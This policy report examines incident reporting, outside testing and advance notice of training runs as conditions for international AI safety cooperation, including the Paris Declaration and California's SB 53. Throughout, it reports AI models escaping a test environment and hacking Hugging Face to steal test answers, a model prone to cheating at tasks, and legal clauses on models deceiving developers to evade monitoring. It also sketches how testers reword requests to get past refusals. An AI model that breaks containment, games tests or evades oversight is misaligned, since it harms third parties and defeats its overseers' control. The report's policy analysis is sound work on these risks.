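# Incident reporting, outside red-teaming and advance notice of large training runs as conditions for international AI safety cooperation

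## The three conditions and the bodies they would apply to

A transparency condition requires a country or company to disclose something, or open it to outsiders, in order to take part in an international body or keep the benefits of membership. Three such conditions recur in proposals for international cooperation on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Participants would have to report incidents in which their AI systems did serious harm or got around the limits placed on them, let outsiders test their models, and announce large training runs (the long computations that produce a model) before starting them.

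Technical safety bodies might set such conditions. These are international organisations or networks that develop tests, share findings or set standards for the safety of advanced AI. The main one today is a network of ten government members, which requires none of the three conditions. In the autumn of 2026, groups of governments, companies and scientists called for more to be done, mostly on incident reporting and testing.

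### What the terms mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and a frontier developer is a company or state organisation that trains such models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model in the summer of 2026. The frontier moves quickly, and other developers are close behind. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A condition that binds only frontier developers therefore covers a dangerous ability for only a few months before other developers have it too.

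In a training run, a developer's computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it performs better. One run might use tens of thousands of specialised chips for three months. Training compute, the measure of a run's size, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips perform. Rules often set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. Advance notice, or pre-registration, is a statement the developer files before the run begins. An undeclared run is one the developer did not announce although the rules required it.

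Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful or forbidden things in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might ask for working malware and, if the model refuses, reword the request as a classroom exercise or a scene in a novel until the model complies or the tester gives up. An outside evaluator is a tester whom the developer neither employs nor controls, such as a private group or an AI security institute like the British one. Some countries call theirs a "safety institute" or use another name. How much evaluators can find depends on their access level, which ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its parameters.

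An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm, or escaped or defeated the limits set for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to steal the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself and gone to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. The models' attempt would have been a near miss if they had failed to get out of the test environment.

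### What each measure shows

Advance notice comes before the model exists. Its recipient can learn who plans to train, how much compute the run will use and when it will start, but not how the model will behave, because nobody knows that yet. Outside testers examine a finished or nearly finished model. They learn what it can do and how its safeguards fail, but only in the situations they thought to try and with the access they had. Incident reports come last, and their readers learn about failures that no tester imagined, but only after something has gone wrong.

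The Hugging Face break-in shows how the three conditions differ. Advance notice might have told governments months earlier that OpenAI was preparing a large model, but it could not have warned them of the break-in. Outside testers might have caught the tendency behind it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cites recent evaluations suggesting that GPT-5.6 Sol is particularly prone to "cheating" at tasks. But the break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so testers brought in only shortly before release could easily have arrived too late. A reporting duty would have covered the break-in, but for some days OpenAI did not know that it had anything to report, and a duty that falls on developers alone misses whatever the victims notice first.

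The measures also support each other. A testing body that receives no notice of training runs cannot tell whether it has seen every model it should, and testers can get ideas from incident reports about what to try next. All three measures still depend on the developer's word unless someone can verify its declarations, which means checking by other means that they are true and complete.

### The International Network

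The existing technical body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, launched it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement in Seoul and were possible members, but the US government confirmed in September 2024 that Kenya would take the final place.

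The members first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that they began with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-made text, images and sound), findings from a first joint testing exercise, and a joint statement on risk assessment. A year later, after talks in San Diego, they removed "safety" from the Network's name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) and presented them as a sharper focus on the science of measurement.

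Most of the work is on evaluation methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first guidance document, which the members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable (down to the settings under which a model generates its answers), draw out a model's full abilities, and log the results. Alongside it, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons or ways to defeat safeguards. Guidance on testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, comes next.

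A testing condition would need this groundwork, since two institutes that score the same model differently cannot tell a developer whether it has passed. But the groundwork gives nobody a right to test anything. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) states intentions throughout. Members "plan" to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", and their work "may include" joint tests and the exchange of results from domestic tests. The statement contains no duty to report incidents, open models to outside testers or give notice of training runs. Such duties would fit poorly there, because the members are government institutes and offices, while the models and the training runs mostly belong to companies that are not members.

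Membership in the Network does not guarantee access to models either. In September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relayed a report from the Telegraph. Until then, the United States had been asking developers to keep unreleased models from Britain, a fellow member and the Network's coordinator. In February, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, had said that the institute would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

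### The Call for Control, September 2026

Two days before the UN Security Council met on AI, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page appeal from national leaders. By 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries had signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as had the president of the European Commission. The appeal stayed open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 signatory countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

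The operative words are "call for". The signatories commit themselves to nothing, and address three requests to three audiences:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They should also see that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
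- UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating" an international institution. It would write standards, make verification possible and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This language has gaps that a drafter would need to fill. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, so it is unclear whether the requirement would come from a law or from the company's own protocol. The Call does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reports or specify who would receive them. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold would also need some way of knowing that a developer is getting close. Advance notice of training runs is one obvious way, but the Call does not mention it.

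### The scientists' letter, October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment, meaning the isolation of a model under test from outside systems. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Developers would at first keep advanced models cut off from external networks and under independent oversight. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a voluntary White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism.

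On reporting, the letter goes further than the Call. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, the demand covers every security incident that involves a containment failure, with eventual publication so that others can learn from it. The demand is also narrower in one respect, since it would not cover serious harm from a released model if there was no containment failure.

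Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not a sign of an existential risk from AI. That may be right, but it is a stronger argument against a new regulator than against a registry, because engineers also learn from records of failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, instead suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release and also handle incident reports. The board would combine two of the three measures in one body.

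### The Paris Declaration, November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November, partly by video, and the meeting produced a declaration that some governments publish as the Paris Call and others as the Paris Declaration. The signature lists differ by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) and omits the tenth, Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although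 their own government did not. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

The versions also differ on verification. In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list. The Dutch text does not go on to explain how verification would work.

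On testing, developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that shows outsiders very little could therefore sign without changing its practice. All the signatories make two broader promises. They commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation, so the strength of this commitment depends on each country's standards. They also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for shared material.

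On incident reporting, the declaration's signatories begin by saying they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but they are less firm about what they would do. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to classify incidents alike and share timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents. The same sentence also covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include many near misses, and ends with the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Anyone who cites the declaration as an agreement to report incidents should cite that sentence rather than the opening one. Policy makers do make one firm promise nearby, to provide secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may know of incidents that a company has kept quiet.

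The declaration does not require advance notice of training runs. The nearest clause is a commitment by developers to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The signatories recognise or acknowledge several other matters without committing to act on them: the need for clear liability when large-scale damage crosses borders, the importance of internal red-teaming and real-time monitoring, the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and the part the International Network can play in making test results comparable. The French safety group CeSIA says the whole declaration lacks teeth.

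### Whether any body requires all three

No international body now makes participation conditional on all three of incident reporting, outside testing and advance notice. The Network requires none of them from its members. The Paris signatories made promises on testing and reporting but attached no penalties, so a company that breaks its promises does not lose a seat, funding or access to others' findings. The institution in the Call for Control is a proposal for UN members to explore, and the scientists' registry has no host.

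The coalition behind the governmental texts is also smaller than the two lists suggest. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both lists, as first published by Finland and then by the Dutch government. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, are on neither list.

| Measure | Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 |
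|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Request to governments: share reports of serious safety incidents | General commitment to reporting; on specific arrangements, signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening them and of exploring a mechanism |
| Outside testing | Request to companies: mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with sufficient access | Commitment by developers to support independent evaluation, where appropriate and in line with existing practice |
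| Advance notice of large training runs | None | None |

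## Deciding who must comply and what they get in return

Drafters of transparency conditions have few precedents to follow. Compliance is effectively voluntary unless each condition specifies who has to comply and those who refuse lose a benefit they value.

### States, developers or both

Companies hold most of the information that a treaty would require states to report. A government can pass on only what its developers tell it, so its promise to report incidents achieves little until domestic law requires them to share that information. Developers can instead sign up directly, as several did in Paris, and begin reporting without waiting for legislation. However, they can also stop when their management changes its mind, and their commitments don't cover models trained by an army or a ministry. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a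 treaty covering both military and civilian models, and both state and private developers.

The more detailed proposals put duties on both states and developers. One comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* names Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those involved, along with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposes an international body to ensure that states adopt model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning levels that trigger a response). Developers would answer to their own governments, which would require independent audits before release. The auditors would need enough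 access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims.

A drafter also has to decide whether the international body checks governments or companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organisation certify whole jurisdictions, much as international aviation and shipping bodies do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers an agency that monitors individual firms and computing clusters, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Certifying jurisdictions is easier to accept because it keeps foreign inspectors out of company buildings, but it depends on the honesty and skill of national regulators. Belfield thought in 2024 that frontier rules need to cover only five to ten companies, few enough for an agency to deal with individually. Open-weight models are now a few months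 behind the frontier, so the list would probably be longer.

### At the door, by tier or for one benefit

The least flexible design is an entry requirement, under which countries must comply to join. It is simple to administer but fails badly when an important country refuses, because the body then gets no information from that country.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) sketched three tiers of membership shortly before the Network's first meeting. Core members would be countries with an established AI security institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the members share, and in return they would help run the Network and maintain strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose government work on AI safety is still young,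 would join working groups and receive selected material but have no vote. Observers could include other countries, universities, international organisations and companies. They would contribute expertise to particular projects but have no formal role in decisions. Adan and colleagues would keep companies at this level because institutes already face criticism for being too close to the industry.

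None of these criteria concerns incident reports, outside testing or advance notice. A country reaches the top tier by having an institute and doing its share of the work. A drafter could keep the three levels but replace the criteria, so that votes and sensitive material go to countries that accept the transparency conditions. A country with an excellent institute and no reporting law would then drop to the second tier, while one with a single developer and a strict reporting law could rise above it. A body that wants to reward both capacity and conduct has to say which takes priority when they conflict.

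The narrowest design ties one benefit to one duty. For instance, only countries that report their own incidents would receive other countries' reports. This is easy to defend because the link between giving and getting is obvious, and it lets a government accept one duty while still debating another. The danger is that governments will accept only the easiest duties, and probably skip advance notice of training runs.

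### What a body can withhold

A technical safety body's own products are poor rewards for compliance, because members want outsiders to use them too. Adan and colleagues say that institutes can share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, and lessons from setting up an institute at very low risk. A country that tests its models badly because nobody shared the method with it also endangers its neighbours.

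Threat information is more valuable, and withholding it is more awkward. Results of tests on a model's hacking ability, for example, involve national security, and Adan and colleagues expect some governments to share them only with countries they already trust with intelligence. Companies may also be less willing to let an institute test their models at all if they know the results will be passed on. Votes are easy to grant or refuse, but they matter only if the body decides something that members care about.

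Companies control some of the benefits that governments want most. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair their systems. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that the programme included no Chinese institution and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government had also restricted foreign access to the most capable version. A technical safety body could offer such access to a member only if both the company and the US government consented.

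Market access and advanced chips are the most valuable benefits. Governments control both through trade law, so an international body can use them as incentives only if those governments agree to act on its advice.

### What the proposals make conditional on what

The Venice scientists mention market access in a single sentence, as one example of how states might enforce standards on each other. They do not specify whose market, which products or who would judge compliance. In a fuller version by Trager and colleagues, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, a state can obtain a certificate only if it restricts trade in AI products with states that have none. Each state that joins therefore increases the trade that states outside lose. The European Union's AI Act applies a related principle by keeping systems that break its rules off the European market. However, a market condition takes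 effect late, when a developer wants to sell something, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing.

Belfield's proposal applies earlier, before a developer can train the model. A country would first pass its own frontier AI regulation, starting by requiring companies to announce large training runs. An International AI Agency would then judge whether the country's rules and practice meet common standards. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", participating states would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met those standards. Governments would also restrict chip access for companies at home, so a developer that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run.

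The chip restriction is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries outside IAEA safeguards. Belfield gives several reasons why chips suit this kind of restriction. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, located in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also become outdated too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. The restriction would affect less than 1% of high-end chips, and would not cover phones or ordinary computers. A country that later came into compliance could buy chips again.

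Belfield also concedes several weaknesses. The scheme encourages smuggling, home-grown chip industries and methods that need less compute, and it would be much less effective if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent a hierarchy that lets some countries import chips and not others.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which "conditional" refers to AI development. Above a compute threshold, development may continue only while AI security institutes are satisfied that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they are not, the state must ensure that development pauses. Membership is not a reward, and the treaty needs both the United States and China to join to be effective. Scholefield and colleagues review joint research, shared benefits and trade as inducements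 to join. They think the last two are the most promising, partly because a 2022 study found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

| Proposal | Who must comply | With what | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adan and colleagues | Countries; companies can only observe | Having an institute and contributing to the Network's work | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared material |
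| IDAIS | States, and developers through them | Global standards, with registration, disclosure and tripwires as a minimum | Access to markets |
| Belfield | States and companies | Frontier regulation that an international agency has certified | Imports of advanced chips; for companies, large clusters of them |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States and developers above a compute threshold | Outside audits of models, security and governance | Continued development of the model |

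### A worked example

A country gains by joining if the benefits that only members get, plus any penalty for outsiders, exceed what it loses by complying. Nobody has measured these amounts, and governments do not decide by adding up units, but an example with arbitrary numbers shows which changes to an agreement's design would matter.

Suppose a country with little testing ability gains 10 units of benefit from membership, because it receives methods, training and warnings that it could not produce. It has few frontier developers and few secrets, so it loses 3 from disclosure. With a net gain of 7, it joins. A leading AI power already has most of what the body offers, so it gains only 4. Its companies have many secrets to keep from competitors and its security services have even more, so it loses 8 from disclosure. Joining would leave it 4 worse off, so it stays out.

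The body can change that result by raising the benefits by more than 4, or by narrowing the disclosure until the loss from it is less than 4. It can also make non-members lose more than 4 by staying out, which would be the purpose of a ban on chip exports to them.

Asking the leading power to disclose less can serve the existing members nearly as well as offering it more benefits. Suppose its full disclosures would bring the members a combined gain of 12 and the power a loss of 8, while the benefits already on offer are worth 4 to it. The members could add slightly more than 4 in new benefits and keep just under 8. Or they could ask for less, say summaries of incidents without details of the model, which would reduce the power's loss to 3 and their own gain to 7. The power would then join for the original benefits, and the members would keep the whole 7 without having to find anything new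 to offer.

Only benefits that outsiders cannot get count in this calculation. If the body publishes test methods that account for 8 of the smaller country's 10 units of benefit, joining adds only 2 units, less than the 3 units of burden, so the country stays out and uses the published methods. Publishing may well be right for safety, but it leaves the body with less to offer countries in return for joining.

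A rival body can have the same effect. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. If such a body offered the smaller country 8 units and asked for no disclosure, a country forced to choose would take the 8 over a net 7. A country free to join both might collect from each. A conditional body that demanded exclusive membership could therefore lose the members it would otherwise win most easily. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) refers to a report that Washington planned to tell signatories of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to duplicate initiatives.

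### Why the leading powers are hardest to move

In the example, the leading country gains little and gives up a lot because it is at the frontier. It has its own testers, models and intelligence on what others are doing, so it has little to learn from the body, and its disclosures are the ones everyone else wants. Both sides know that the body needs the leading country more than the reverse.

The strongest forms of pressure do not fix this, because the leading powers control them. Nobody can use American chips to put pressure on the United States. Washington has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 for other purposes, so threatening to withhold chips would add no pressure. Only an offer to relax the controls in return for compliance would change China's incentives. Belfield points out that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to gain access to chips by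 complying, which the present controls do not, but also expects that the agency would probably consist of US allies without China. Washington has not been offering to relax the controls. When it proposed an AI incident alert system to Beijing in September 2026, it kept export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Market access is a broader incentive, since American and Chinese developers both want foreign customers, but it influences companies more than governments. The European Union can require a developer to document a model before selling it in Europe, but it can't use market access to make the American or Chinese government announce what a military laboratory is training.

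### The case for talking without conditions

Perhaps a body should not set conditions if they work worst on the countries that matter most. MacCarthy and Schonander make a version of this argument about the dialogue on AI that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold when they met in May 2026. They want regular technical exchanges on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and unreliable systems in critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for what the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would test models and adopt safeguards because it thinks it should, and would tell the other what it has learned.

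There is a good case for this, because safeguards that a country adopts for its own reasons survive when a bargain collapses, while those it adopted as its half of the bargain are at risk. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. Both countries also have their own reasons to act on the newer risks. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, alongside American ones among the systems that went beyond the intended scope of safety tests in the summer of 2026.

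Bargaining also affects who attends. At a US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade and political complaints. If chips or access to models are part of the negotiation, trade officials will have a reason to come. Safety demands can also appear to have other motives. Almost all Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see any pressure to restrict them as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

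The strongest objection to conditions is that sharing safety knowledge with one country also protects people in others. If a testing institute finds a way to stop models from escaping their test environments and withholds it from a country that will not report incidents, the next model to escape there may disrupt hospitals in the institute's own country. A body that withholds warnings from countries that refuse to disclose therefore risks harming its own members too.

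MacCarthy and Schonander cite two other American analysts who want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both go too far for now and would leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Even McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, so trading chips for transparency has few supporters in this debate.

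The parallel approach gives participants no reason to disclose anything embarrassing, such as a failed safeguard or a break-in. After two years of joint work on testing, members of the International Network still owe each other no incident reports. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest "perhaps" adding a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happens. That would be a basic reporting duty, but without some consequence for silence, it would depend on goodwill when it is least reliable.

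### China's objection to terms set by others

Chinese officials object mainly to who writes the rules. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, told a UN meeting that all countries are entitled to take part in AI governance, including its decisions, on an equal footing. Ma wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, called for standards with broad consensus, and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far. The ministry kept to this position in June 2026, when spokesperson Mao Ning called for an "equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

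China's tone sharpened in September 2026, after Amodei called for companies to slow the advance of their models. Guo Jiakun, another spokesperson, responded by warning of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later, Guo added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, and pointed to China's newly updated AI Safety Governance Framework (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Lim described China's demand more positively, saying that Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards (*China is ready to address AI risks,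 just not on US terms*, 2026).

These statements reject rules written by others and a slowdown on American terms. They do not reject incident reporting, outside testing or advance notice as such, and they do not deny that the risks exist. China's minister of state security had just published an essay on six AI risks, including a threat to the country's political regime, as Rao (2026) notes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

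On the second point, the proposals give the complaint some basis. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting Chinese universities, research groups or prominent individuals as associates or observers, which would give China a presence but no vote. Belfield's agency would probably set standards without China and then apply them to everyone who wants chips. Beijing could refuse either arrangement without having anything to hide. It might also have something to hide, since "equal footing" is a convenient objection for a state that would dislike disclosure on any terms. Offering terms that meet the objection is the way to find out.

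### Reciprocal duties, joint drafting and open entry

One such offer is to give every leading power the same duty. The United States would start reporting its incidents to China on the day China started reporting to it. This differs from swapping chips for restraint because both sides give the same thing, and it changes the sums in the worked example. Suppose two leading powers each gain 4 from the body, lose 8 by disclosing, and gain 5 from reading what the other discloses. A power that joins alone still ends up 4 worse off, but if both join, each ends up 1 better off.

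That works only if non-members cannot read the disclosures. If the body publishes everything immediately, a power that stays out gets the 5 without giving anything in return, which is more than the 1 it would get by joining, so neither joins. Sharing disclosures confidentially among members and publishing them later keeps most of the incentive to join. Since neither power wants to go first, the agreement should take effect only when both have ratified it.

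The US and Chinese governments at least use compatible language. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). A week later, Guo described the new China-US AI Dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Getting either government to accept the other's testers would be much harder than getting them to send each other notices.

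Joint drafting answers the complaint about authorship because the countries that will owe a duty would write its definitions together, before anyone has to accept it. The Venice statement is modest evidence that this can work, since Chinese and Western scientists agreed on registration, disclosure and even market access as a means of enforcement. But they were not speaking for governments, and governments that draft by consensus tend to produce phrases like the Paris Declaration's "as appropriate". Drafters who want China to sign will probably have to accept less precise wording.

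Under open entry with conditional benefits, any country could join without accepting the three duties. It would receive incident definitions, evaluation standards, testing software and urgent warnings, which the other members want it to have anyway. It would receive confidential incident reports, detailed test results and joint research money only if it accepted the matching duty. This answers the strongest objection to conditions, because no country would lose a safety warning by refusing to disclose. It also competes better with WAICO, which welcomes all countries, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

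Voting rights are difficult to allocate. Limiting them to countries that accept the duties would let China say again that others are setting its terms, but extending them to everyone would let countries that disclose nothing help decide what the rest must disclose. A workable compromise would let every member draft and vote on technical standards, and leave decisions about confidential material to the members that contribute it.

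The nuclear system roughly ties benefits to compliance. According to Belfield, 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA, which promotes civilian nuclear energy as well as inspecting it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. But much of that treaty's force comes from suppliers' ability to refuse sales to countries that want to buy. In AI, the most important supplier is the United States, where many of the developers whose models the other members most want tested are also based.

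## Defining which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Countries that exchange incident reports need to agree on what an incident is. Otherwise a country with a narrow definition can keep its promise to report while sending almost nothing and receiving everyone else's reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and the American and European rules still differ.

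A drafter must decide which events count as incidents, whether near misses count, whether the duty to report covers events during training, testing and internal use, and how quickly a developer must report events of different severity. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case for each choice because it was serious but fell outside the American law then in force.

### The Hugging Face breach

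Hugging Face contained the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own cybersecurity test, and the known harm was to one company's systems and data.

OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI. The company had no such duty in its home state. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

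OpenAI then asked California for a stricter law, though it had originally opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the same request in late August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the breach in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's products lack adequate safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*) and that this led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state sued over a breach that was not serious enough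 for OpenAI to have to report to it.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
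- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
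- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

The agents stole test answers, not model weights, so the clause on weights does not apply. They carried out a cyberattack on their own and evaded control, both of which the catastrophic-risk clause describes, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of them, but this caused no known injury.

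The deception clause is the closest fit. A lawyer could argue that the test was meant to draw out hacking inside an enclosure, not an escape from it, so the exception for tests should not apply. But the clause also requires that the model deceived OpenAI, which is different from getting past a technical barrier, and that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that didn't want to report could argue that neither requirement was met.

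These clauses produce odd results for other events too. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if one person is hurt, but if the model instead does $900 million of damage and hurts nobody, the developer need not report it unless the deception clause applies.

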